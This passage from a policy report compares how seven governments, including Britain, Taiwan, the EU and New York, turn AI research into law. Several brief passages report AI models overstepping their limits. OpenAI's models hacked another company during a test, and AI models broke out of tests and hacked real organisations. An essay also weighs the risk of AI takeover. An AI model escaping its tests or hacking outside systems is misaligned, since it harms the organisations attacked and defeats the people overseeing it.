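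In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister, Narayan, offered a historical parallel that supports both sides. Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little, Narayan said, because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. But the 1833 Act also gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, whereas the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 experts, has to be invited in.

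Statutory powers would not have solved every problem. A law covering models sold in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer it to British customers. The business committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give the institute leverage over ordinary commercial releases. British customers might then get some models later than everyone else. Such a law would do little about a model that the American government wanted to keep in the United States.

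Parliament could also leave the institute as it is and give the legal powers to a separate regulator. This might keep the researchers from becoming inspectors, but companies would still think about who might receive the findings.

### Mandate and capacity

Schwab and colleagues found a similar imbalance elsewhere. They examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models but have some influence over how people use them. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

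Almost every evaluation body in the study lacked the power to act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues conclude that where the governments studied deal with AI models themselves, they build the capacity to observe the models rather than impose duties on developers. Britain has done the same on a larger scale.

A legal mandate is not enough either. The study classifies what legal and policy texts require, so a binding provision counts as binding whether or not anyone enforces it. New York City's consumer department could fine employers over their bias audits, but it missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors later found. The British institute's staff, by contrast, are very good at finding problems but have no authority to make anyone fix them. The EU's AI Office has both legal powers and specialists, though it has yet to complete a case.

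Britain's experience also suggests that governments need more than expertise to control AI. The government built the expertise first, on the understanding that rules would follow, but it has not introduced them.

In Britain, policymakers up to and including the prime minister took up AI governance research, but the promised law was never enacted. Testing therefore still depends on companies' consent, and Parliament has no frontier AI rules to enforce or correct.

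## Taiwan: a citizens' deliberation on fraudulent online advertising

In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked several hundred randomly chosen citizens how large online platforms should deal with false and AI-generated content. In the cases so far, most of the advice came from experts, companies and campaign groups. Less than four months after the ministry consulted the citizens, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that put new duties on those platforms. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has since credited the citizens with the law's main ideas.

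Facebook and other platforms were carrying fraudulent advertisements in which celebrities appeared to recommend investments. Many used deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. An opposition legislator presented Tang with police figures showing that fraud cases rose from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023 (Taipei Times, 2024). Tang blamed generative AI, which lets one person impersonate more than 100 people at a time.

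### How the ministry chose the citizens

The ministry commissioned the event from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which worked with a Stanford laboratory using a method called deliberative polling. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. They then fill in the questionnaire again, so the organisers can see how discussion changed their views.

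According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers. They sent them from 111, a number reserved for the government, so that people would not mistake the invitation for a scam. They received 1,760 valid replies and picked participants to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. On 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups consisted of people who work in digital industries. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 people stayed to the end and completed both questionnaires.

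Stanford's software chaired the groups in place of a human. It set the speaking order, limited each person's time, prompted quiet members to speak and produced a live transcript. If the automatic summary was wrong, participants could interrupt and correct it. Each group then sent two questions to a panel of academics.

Tang has given conflicting accounts of how AI was used afterwards. In a May 2024 conversation with British civil servants (archive.tw, 2024), Tang said that officials drafting the anti-fraud law had relied on "old-fashioned reading" of the discussions, not an AI summary. In a later talk, Tang said that a language model had combined the groups' ideas into a package, and that more than 85% of people were happy with it after a vote. The ministry's report mentions no such vote, but gives separate results for about twenty proposals, many of them near 85%. The May 2024 account is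 more credible, because Tang gave it within weeks of the event and it makes the technology look less impressive.

### What the participants recommended

The official subject was AI and "information integrity", roughly how far people can rely on what they find online, rather than fraudulent advertising. One of the four questions participants discussed was whether platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more. The other three were about how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users and raise standards.

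| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms make users label AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms suspend serious offenders until a review | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| The government bears primary responsibility | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| The government imposes heavy fines for harmful use of AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms bear primary responsibility | 85.3% | −3.2 |
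| An independent civic group oversees fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Participants supported nearly all of these proposals before discussing them, so the ministry could have learned much the same from an ordinary opinion poll. The exception is the disclosure of algorithms, where support fell from 83% to 56% after the discussion. The organisers don't explain the fall, but it is the best evidence that the discussion changed minds.

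Participants also did not settle who should have primary responsibility. Proposals to give it to the platforms and to the government each had more than 85% support. This was possible because participants rated each proposal separately from 0 to 10, and the organisers counted any score above 5 as support.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' first announcement, *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI to promote*, summarized the discussions in three outcomes: the public should help write AI rules and penalties; platforms should identify trustworthy information or offer reliable ways to verify it; and platforms should manage information and security well enough that people can tell which ones to trust.

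In April Tang made more specific requests, asking Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to label AI output and cite its sources, suspend users who persistently post deceptive content, and mark AI-generated images so that viewers can tell where they came from. The companies mostly described what they were already doing, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Tang told them, "I'm not speaking as a regulator here", but added that a coming anti-fraud act would include some of the measures.

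### What reached the law

The Cabinet took up the draft Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 9 May, and the legislature passed it on 12 July (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the Taipei law firm Winkler Partners, sets out the duties of advertising platforms article by article. The ministry applied these duties to services run by Google, Line, Meta and TikTok.

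| What participants wanted | What the Act requires of platforms | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | Labels on advertisements that show a person's likeness made with AI | Partial, since ordinary posts are not covered |
| Suspension of serious offenders | Suspension of accounts behind suspected fraudulent advertisements | Good, for advertising |
| Heavy fines | Fines of up to NT$10 million (about US$345,000), and more for serious violations | Good |
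| Reliable ways to verify information | Identity checks on whoever places and pays for an advertisement | Partial |
| Official tests of AI models for information integrity | Nothing comparable | None |
| A public role in rules and oversight | Nothing comparable | None |

Several of the Act's toughest provisions have no counterpart in the proposals that participants rated. A platform must remove a suspected fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice. If it doesn't, it can be liable, together with the advertiser, for victims' losses. Foreign platforms must appoint a representative in Taiwan, and the government can slow down or block a service that persistently breaks the law.

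### Whose ideas were they?

Tang later said of the policies, "These were not my ministerial ideas. They were people's ideas," but the record from before the assembly doesn't support that claim.

The legislature had already added articles to the law on investment advice in June 2023, according to the official gazette (Presidential Office, *總統府公報 第7670號*, 2023). That law gave platforms 24 hours after a police notice to remove a fraudulent investment advertisement (Chung and Chung, *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*). Tang said a platform that ignored such a notice was liable for a victim's entire loss. The 2024 Act therefore extended these rules to other kinds of fraudulent advertising.

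Identity checks were not new either. *第11屆第1會期業務報告*, a report to the legislature by Tang's Ministry of Digital Affairs with figures up to 4 March, already included a plan to require verified digital signatures on online investment advertisements. Tang has also presented a law on digital signatures as a result of the assembly, but on 7 March, more than two weeks before the assembly met, Tang was already urging legislators to pass the amendments to that law quickly.

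The Ministry of Digital Affairs was also under pressure to act. Its *針對堵詐、阻詐成效（第一季）書面報告* (2024) reproduces legislators' complaint that the government's anti-fraud plan mentioned the interior ministry 127 times and the digital ministry only ten times. The ministry's first announcement about the assembly did not mention an anti-fraud law. The ministry's full report describes the citizens' views as in line with the draft law, a more modest claim than Tang's.

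Of the Act's provisions, the rule on labelling deepfakes is the most likely to reflect some influence from the citizens, because it closely follows what they discussed. A draft of the Act from before 23 March would show whether the ministry already intended to include the rule.

The assembly did give the ministry political support. Tang told the British officials that legislators had been asking whether the public really wanted the ministry to hold Facebook to account, and were pleased with the 85% figure. This mattered in a legislature where no party had a majority. Tang, the law's best-known advocate in the ministry, left office on 20 May, before it passed.

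So officials used the assembly largely as political ammunition. Weiss accepted this use of research if everyone could see the evidence and nobody distorted it. The ministry met the first condition by publishing the results in detail. Tang's later accounts, which describe a vote on a package, come close to distorting the evidence.

### Fraudulent advertising since the law

In June 2025 the ministry announced that fake celebrity advertisements had fallen below 1,000 a week, from more than 30,000 in May 2024, according to Taipei Times (2025). That is a fall of about 97%. Tang says deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% and calls the problem "all but solved in Taiwan".

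The fall is too large to dismiss, but it is hard to say how much of it the law caused. The ministry credited AI detection. The starting figure comes from before the Act existed, and the identity checks began only in January 2025. The count also covers only one kind of advertisement, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs has since said that fraudsters rotate accounts and change identities to avoid detection.

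Figures for money lost are less consistent. *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties*, from Digital Watch, cites a magazine's estimate that victims were losing NT$400 million (about US$13 million) a day, with 70% of the losses tied to Facebook. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, says that monthly losses from online scams fell by half, or nearly US$700 million, in the first year of the government's wider anti-fraud programme, which covered much more than advertising. That would leave losses of around US$700 million a month, whereas the magazine's estimate comes to about US$400 million, so the two figures must measure different things.

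The evidence that officials are enforcing the Act is clearer. In May 2025 the ministry issued the first fine under the Act, charging Meta NT$1 million (about US$33,000) for two advertisements that did not disclose who had commissioned and paid for them, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (2025). The amount is trivial for Meta, but the ministry sets fines per advertisement, so they could add up. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Taipei's city government twice reported Meta that summer for missing the 24-hour deadline and asked the ministry to fine it again.

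### Why the government acted, and the vTaiwan comparison

The law probably passed quickly mainly because the public was already familiar with the harm. The legislator who questioned Tang said that about 60% of people in Taiwan received a scam call or saw a fraudulent advertisement at least once a week. Legislators also had a personal interest, since fraudsters impersonated them as well as film stars.

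The assembly's question was broad, though people often cite a narrow question as another reason for the success. Officials narrowed it afterwards by choosing the parts that suited a law on advertising. The ministry promised only to discuss the results with the companies in April, which it did. It had no legal duty to put any of them into law.

An earlier Taiwanese process, vTaiwan, helps test these explanations. Civic-minded programmers started it in 2014 to discuss digital policy with officials, and the government was free to ignore its conclusions. Tang described it on archive.tw (2020) as a meetup every Wednesday evening, where "whomever shows up are the right people". vTaiwan used Polis, software that lets participants vote on each other's short statements and shows which statements have support across opposing camps.

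In its best-known case, about Uber, the organisers asked how people felt about someone without a professional licence charging strangers for a ride arranged through an app, rather than what they thought of the sharing economy. The result reached the legislature, though Tang says it took months. A concrete question and an ongoing dispute were therefore enough to get the result considered without a commitment from the government.

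In 2024 the citizens were a random sample, which Tang says gave legislators more confidence in the result. The ministry was also about to start regulating advertising platforms and wanted new powers over them. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that officials act fastest on citizens' advice when they already want the same thing. In Amsterdam, officials continued a project they wanted after the Participation Council advised the city to stop it.

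Taiwan has a stronger arrangement for petitions. When 5,000 people sign one on the government's Join platform, the responsible ministry must answer, though it may refuse the request.

### Public input run by AI companies

AI companies ran similar exercises at about the same time. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that also worked with Taiwan's ministry, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later took a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to the rules for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI took part in a survey of 1,000 Americans that year and gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views. Meta's representative at Tang's April meeting said the company had run forums with Stanford since 2022, including one with participants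 from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain.

A company can act on such advice without waiting for a legislature. But in each of these exercises the company decided which results to use, and participants could do nothing about the ones it left out. A company's decision also doesn't bind its competitors, whereas Taiwan's law applies to every large advertising platform.

### Objections to citizens' assemblies

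A few hundred people are enough to estimate opinion in a country of 23 million, although critics often object that they are not. A truly random sample of 436 would normally put a result of 85% within three or four points of the correct figure. The more serious problem is self-selection, since fewer than 1% of the text messages produced a valid reply. Only 12% of participants had no college education, and 93% needed a computer or the internet at work, compared with 54% of the workforce. The organisers corrected the results for age, gender and region but not for education.

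Tang answers that the subject mainly concerned people who are online, which in Taiwan is nearly everyone of working age. That justifies meeting online, but not hearing so little from people with less schooling, who may judge a suspicious advertisement differently. Organisers could invite more people from groups that seldom reply, or weight the results by education.

A more serious problem is that the organiser chooses the question. Newsom set the scope of California's expert report, and Taiwan's ministry likewise commissioned an assembly on a subject where it wanted more authority. Nearly all the proposals asked platforms or the government to do more, and participants had no obvious way to say that existing law was enough. Their trust in the ministry also rose by nine points, to 68%. Seven outside scholars did advise on the briefing material, which included arguments against each proposal,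 and Tang says an earlier public consultation had identified deceptive content as a leading concern. An independent body could still choose the questions for future assemblies.

Some critics also doubt that citizens can decide technical matters in an afternoon. Participants' quiz scores rose by only about half a question between the first quiz and the last. They strongly supported marking AI-generated images, but OpenAI's representative told Tang's meeting that such marks are "not foolproof by any means", since a screenshot can remove them. A fraudster is also unlikely to label a fake voluntarily. Supporters reply that citizens should decide what they want protected and leave the method to engineers. That approach suits the question of whether platforms should pay for victims' losses, which is about fairness, but the organisers did not ask it. Someone whose face appears in a fraudulent advertisement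 may benefit more from contestability, a quick way to challenge the platform's decision, than from a place in an assembly.

Taiwanese officials took up the citizens' views where they supported existing plans. The legislature enacted those plans, and the ministry has begun to enforce them. Participants also asked for the public to have a role in correcting the rules, but the Act did not include one.

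## What the cases show about why the gap persists and what narrows it

| Case | Uptake | Enactment | Implementation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Strong: an expert report shaped the bill | Partial: the law passed without audits | Partial: in force, but missed its first major incident | Weak: an investigation and calls to amend |
| European Union | Strong: researchers wrote the code | Strong: binding duties for AI models | Begun: no ruling or fine yet | Partial: works better for legislators than for the people affected |
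| US government | Partial: many researchers heard, few traces of their advice | Failed: no general AI law | Mixed: agencies complied when pressed | Partial: one president undid another's work |
| New York City | Strong: audits became a legal duty | Partial: rulemaking narrowed the law | Weak: little visible compliance | Weak: promises after a state audit |
| Amsterdam | Strong: the city followed researchers' advice | Absent: no council vote before the pilot | Strong, though the model failed | Late, and only for the software |
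| United Kingdom | Strong: researchers work inside government | Failed: no frontier AI law | Voluntary tests only | Absent: no rules to correct |
| Taiwan | Partial: where citizens agreed with existing plans | Strong: a law within four months | Begun: first fine in 2025 | Weak: no role for the public |

Uptake did best, partly because officials in all seven places had already asked researchers or citizens for advice. The table leaves out governments that never asked, so it cannot show how often research fails to reach officials at all. The choice of cases does not explain why correction did so badly.

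Amsterdam fits the four links poorly. Its officials followed the advice and the result was still bad, so closing the gap between research and practice does not guarantee a good outcome.

### Does better communication help?

In most of these cases, research got past uptake, the stage where it would have stalled if the communication explanation were right. The British prime minister and legislators in Sacramento understood what researchers told them, and NIST turned down a request that was short and plain.

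There is good evidence, though, that a cheap programme can increase policymakers' use of research. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration in the United States matches congressional offices with researchers who answer questions about policy on children and families. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, by the team behind the programme, describes a randomised trial during the 2019–2020 Congress. Offices that got the service were over 20% more likely to introduce bills on these subjects that included research evidence. The service cost about $1,600 per office, with the researchers volunteering their time. At that price, serving all 535 members of Congress would cost roughly $860,000.

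Because the offices that got help were chosen at random, this is stronger evidence than exists for most ways of narrowing the gap. Those offices used more research language in their bills, but they did not introduce more bills. The reported results don't show whether the bills passed or whether the research changed what they required. The trial also did not involve AI, where companies have much more money at stake than in most family policy.

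Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, report that over 30 years, federal bills on behavioural health that explicitly referenced scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law than bills that did not. This is only a correlation. A sponsor with experienced staff and a real chance of success has more reason to look up studies, so the references may indicate a serious bill rather than help it pass.

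### How far power explains the results

The power explanation fits the cases better. In California, Brussels and New York, officials settled on weaker rules that were closer to what companies had asked for. But Illinois enacted the audits that California had dropped, and Taiwan made platforms liable for fraud victims' losses. In Amsterdam, city staff built the software themselves and there is no sign that a company pushed for it, so industry influence cannot explain why it failed. The simplest version of the explanation also fits poorly with Schwab and colleagues' survey, which found that binding rules were rare across twenty jurisdictions even though none of them hosts a frontier developer.

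What the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture" is fairly easy to test. It occurs when well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 2,664 public comments that US federal agencies received on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used software to extract the sources that each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length.

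A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and government bodies 2.2 times. For research articles alone, universities cited about eight times as many as businesses. These figures suggest that companies were not overwhelming officials with evidence. Tran and colleagues add that businesses' low citation rate is at odds with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", the phrase at the centre of California's dispute over SB 1047.

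Trade associations, which represent many of the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did, so companies may leave the sourced arguments to their associations. The study measures what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it, and earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company that can meet the official in charge has less need to cite sources. The study therefore weakens the claim that companies win through public comments, but it doesn't address the claim about private access, for which Brussels provides the best evidence.

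### Speed, capacity and values

The pacing problem explains rather little of the gap. New York's law failed even though its auditors compare hiring rates using much the same method as federal guidelines from 1978. Legislators can keep up with technology when they agree that something is urgent. Taiwan's legislature passed its anti-fraud law about two months after the Cabinet took up the draft.

Collingridge's dilemma fits the cases better, since California's legislators had to define a reportable incident before a serious one had happened. But they had narrowed an earlier definition that might have covered the first serious incident, so a lack of foresight was not the only problem. The cases do support Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to change, which the legislators did not follow for the narrower definition.

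A lack of state capacity explains why New York's inspectors found so few violations, and it explains some of Europe's delays. It cannot explain the gap in Britain, which has the experts but lacks the legislation. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be a well-staffed agency that left a rule unenforced, and none of the seven cases contains a clear example. The EU's AI Office will be a good test of the explanation.

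Disagreements about values were clearest where officials had to decide what counts as harm. Those in Brussels argued over whether companies must assess discrimination, and those in Amsterdam had to choose one measure of fairness over others. But better evidence sometimes brought opponents together, so values do not explain all of the disagreement. A welfare official in Amsterdam gave up on the software after seeing the pilot's results. OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had opposed, after its own models had hacked another company. Both were responding to a failure in their own organisation rather than to a research paper. OpenAI was also under public pressure by then, so its change of position is weak evidence that it changed its mind.

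### When two explanations fit the same facts

Power and state capacity often predict the same result, because a government may be short of inspectors by choice.

The New York case partly separates these explanations. The city's consumer department blamed limited resources, yet it declined to fully investigate potential violations that state auditors had already found. If a staff shortage had been the only problem, the department would have had good reason to use the auditors' findings. Enforcement was evidently a low priority, though nobody has shown that employers asked for that.

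Sometimes the two explanations describe a single process. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, quotes a legislative researcher with a social science degree and no scientific background. The researcher explained that staff do not use research they cannot digest, "so lobbyists are really helpful". The lack of capacity gives lobbyists their power, so trained staff would reduce both problems.

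Power and values are even harder to tell apart from outside. A governor who doubts the evidence and a governor who wants to please a local industry may veto the same bill and give the same reasons. Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires proof that the industry caused the policy shift, and politicians seldom leave such proof.

### Is the shortage one of will or of knowledge?

People who want to narrow the gap disagree about what to do first. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026, argues for advocacy. Its writer runs CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank that does advocacy, and warns readers to discount the argument for that reason.

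The essay starts from measures that experts recommend but nobody requires. One is screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop customers from buying the genes of a dangerous virus. The US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but no American law requires it. The essay also cites SaferAI's ratings of how well companies manage risk. The best company scored 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%.

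The writer attributes this to low awareness. By the writer's estimate, most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the writer would like that ratio to be one to one or even reversed. Repetition matters more than novelty in advocacy because officials rarely change their minds after a single meeting.

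SaferAI's figures only partly support the argument. The 24 points between 35% and 59% represent practices that some company already uses and others could copy. No company uses the practices behind the remaining 41 points, and the score cannot show whether companies are unwilling to adopt them or don't know how.

The evidence about awareness is thinner. It rests mainly on the writer's own meetings and on a word search of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation, only one of which mentioned "takeover". After a reader objected, the writer added that about 7% raised loss of control in some form. The low count may also mean that the organisations cared more about other issues, such as cyber risks, which came up in about a third of the submissions.

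The essay's "political will" explanation is largely about communication, even though the term suggests power, because its remedy is more conversation. It therefore has the same weakness as the communication explanation. Schumer's forums and the letter to Burnham both reached senior leaders, but neither has led to a law on frontier models.

Some people would rather wait for an accident to persuade officials to act, as plane crashes did for aviation safety. The essay argues that an accident leads to rules only if officials already understand what it means. Its example is Mythos, which made ministers' staff worry about hacking but not about losing control of AI. Events since then have given more support to the case for waiting. AI models broke out of tests and hacked real organisations that summer, and by December members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. None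 has passed, however, so the essay's point about preparation still holds.

Dean Ball, who has advised on AI policy in Washington and California, raises another objection, that hasty rules can lock in a bad approach. The essay replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous. Their disagreement turns mainly on that probability, and talking to more officials won't settle it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can accept everything the essay reports about policymakers and still agree with Ball.

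*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) suggests that knowledge is missing too. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

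They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjustment for shared authorship, papers on these topics made up only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. About 21 papers in total covered advertising, marketing or hiring.

A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and the sample leaves out older kinds of software, such as Amsterdam's welfare model. Nobody knows what the right percentage would be. Research on the stage before release matters too, since the OpenAI hack happened during a test. Even so, a New York official who wanted to know how AI affects hiring would find little help in this literature.

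Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, while CeSIA's head wants officials to hear more about existential risk. They therefore disagree about which risks deserve attention as well as the value of more research.

Their arguments overlap on access to records of how people use AI models. Companies hold these records, and publishing evidence of harm could expose them to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted academics samples of the records, auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators the power to demand the rest. Companies are unlikely to agree to all of this without a law, so the political will to pass one would have to come before the research.

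Which shortage matters more depends on the decision. One way to tell is to ask whether a willing official with full legal powers would know what to do. In Britain, such an official largely would, because Parliament could require companies to submit to the tests that the AI Security Institute already runs. Amsterdam's officials were willing but still could not build a fair model. The EU had the law for high-risk uses but lacked the technical standards. CeSIA itself is helping the AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation, which would be unnecessary if enough were already known.

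Arms control has had both shortages at once. In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how to verify that no one was testing underground. The American government paid for a large research programme in seismology, because negotiators needed an answer that universities had little reason to look for. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, and a treaty that did was not concluded until 1996. Detection had improved enormously by then, but the Cold War had also ended.

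### Scientific advice inside legislatures

A legislature can reduce its dependence on lobbyists by employing its own experts. *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures*, a Rutgers University project (Shields and Agbo Eje, 2026), found that very few state legislators have a background in AI. It recommends adding expertise to legislative staff and encouraging more scientists to run for office.

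New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025) found that 231 of 7,523 state legislators (3.07%) had a background in science, engineering or healthcare in March 2025, down from 309 (4.09%) six months earlier. The drop may be smaller, because the lab counts 193 healthcare professionals in one place and 137 in another. Using 193 would raise the March total to as much as 287. On either count, most of these legislators come from healthcare and only 22 are engineers, so electing a few more scientists would not give most committees someone who understands how to test an AI model, and hiring staff is quicker and more reliable.

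Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and its scientists and other specialists wrote reports for committees. A board with equal numbers from both parties oversaw the work, and the reports usually laid out options instead of recommending one. The office cost roughly $20 million a year and produced about 750 studies. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it to save money, but Congress never repealed the law that created it.

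Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment have wanted to bring it back since Congress defunded it in 1995. A bipartisan office might be especially useful for AI, because the two parties cite few of the same computer science papers. But critics thought the office's reports took too long, and even an excellent report might not lead a committee to act. The Government Accountability Office has also had a science and technology team since 2019, which does some of the same work.

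Fellowships are a smaller version of the idea. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, usually for a year. A fellow can explain a paper to a legislator on the day of a vote, which is an advantage over an outside report. But fellows often leave about when they have learned how a committee works, while permanent staff stay and remember what went wrong with the last bill.

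### An international scientific panel

The United Nations has tried something similar globally with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts that first met in March 2026. In its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July, the panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also described a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which the evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act. Bommasani and colleagues had offered California a partial solution by widening what counts as evidence.

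In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the panel with older bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and each cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and governments deliberately gave themselves much less control over it. Developing countries wanted some link to governments, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for influence.

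The design makes the panel faster and protects it from political editing, but it also makes the panel's findings easier for governments to reject, because no government has approved them. A government that has approved a climate summary will find it awkward to reject the findings later. The panel is also not fully independent of companies, since four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. Oweke adds that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel and settled for a vague resolution.

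Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train AI systems, although the panel's report traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". Salvaggio expects governments to carry the omission into their policies. That may happen, but a law can define AI as a machine and still put duties on its makers, as the EU's AI Act does. The objection is more useful as a warning that forty experts trying to stay neutral still have to make choices that others will regard as political.

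The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. It may help most in countries that cannot afford their own evaluators, since much of the research that governments cite comes from a few rich countries and China.

### What each repair costs and does

| Repair | Link it mainly helps | Known cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert commission | Uptake | About nine months of work by 23 authors in California | A law followed, without the audits |
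| Open drafting | Uptake and enactment | Over nine months, with nearly 1,000 participants in the EU | Most leading developers signed, but access was unequal |
| In-house evaluators | Uptake, and the skills to implement a later law | £66 million a year in Britain | Companies fixed weaknesses; no law followed |
| Funded enforcement | Implementation | More than 140 staff at the EU's AI Office | State auditors in New York found 17 potential violations where the city had found one |
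| Citizens' deliberation | Enactment | One online meeting of 447 people in Taiwan | Gave political support to existing plans |
| Matching researchers with legislators | Uptake | About $1,600 per congressional office | A randomised trial, but not on AI |
| Scientific staff in legislatures | Uptake | Roughly $20 million a year for the former US office | Many reports, little proof of an effect on laws |
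| International panel | Uptake | No clear figure; 40 experts and a yearly report | Too early to judge |

The cheapest way to narrow the gap has the best evidence, more because it is easier to test than because it is more valuable. Researchers can randomly assign congressional offices to a programme and compare the results, which isn't possible with governments and AI Security Institutes.

Six of the eight repairs help uptake, which was already the strongest link in the cases. Researchers and the foundations that fund them may prefer the part of the process where researchers have something to do. Enforcement gets less attention, though Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, puts it first in a policy brief for the EU. The brief recommends that the EU use 2026 to 2028 to enforce existing rules, with enough public staff to do so, and to build public AI infrastructure. The New York case shows that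 money may not be enough, because an agency also has to want to find violations.

None of the eight is designed mainly for correction. Outsiders with access to records helped with correction in the cases. The State Comptroller could inspect the New York department's files, and journalists could run their tests on Amsterdam's data because the city agreed to cooperate. Many governments already have public auditors, so giving them a few people who understand AI would probably cost far less than a new institute. Auditors can expose a failure but usually cannot force anyone to fix it, as the Comptroller discovered.

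### Why one repair may change little

A simple calculation shows why it matters which link a repair helps. Suppose three of the links each succeed 70% of the time and the fourth only 10%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the links are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at another.

| Change | Calculation | Proposals that get through |
|---|---|---|
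| None | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 3% |
| Make one strong link perfect | 1.0 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 5% |
| Raise the weak link to 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 24% |

This comparison somewhat favors the weak link, because it improves by 60 percentage points and the strong one by only 30. But improving the weak link also helps more when the improvements are equal. Ten extra points on a strong link raise the total from 3.4% to 3.9%, while ten extra points on the weak link double the total to 6.9%. The weak link may be weak because it is expensive or politically difficult to fix, so the best repair also depends on how much money and political effort each point requires.

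The main obstacle differs from place to place. Another expert commission would do little for Britain, where ministers already have the advice but Parliament has no bill. In New York, a better-designed audit would achieve little as long as employers can ignore the law with little risk.

Real links are unlikely to be independent. A proposal that everyone likes will tend to pass all four, and one that a powerful industry dislikes may fail at several. In the extreme case, every proposal in the 10% that pass the weak link also passes the other three, so 10% get through in total. Raising a strong link to 100% would then change nothing, while raising the weak link to 70% could let through as many as 70%.

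A change that strengthens one link can also weaken another. California's legislators made SB 53 easier to enact by removing the audits that would have shown whether companies were complying. Changes like this make a bill more likely to pass but less likely to be implemented successfully, so more laws may pass without any more of them working.

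## What the gap means for democratic control of AI deployment

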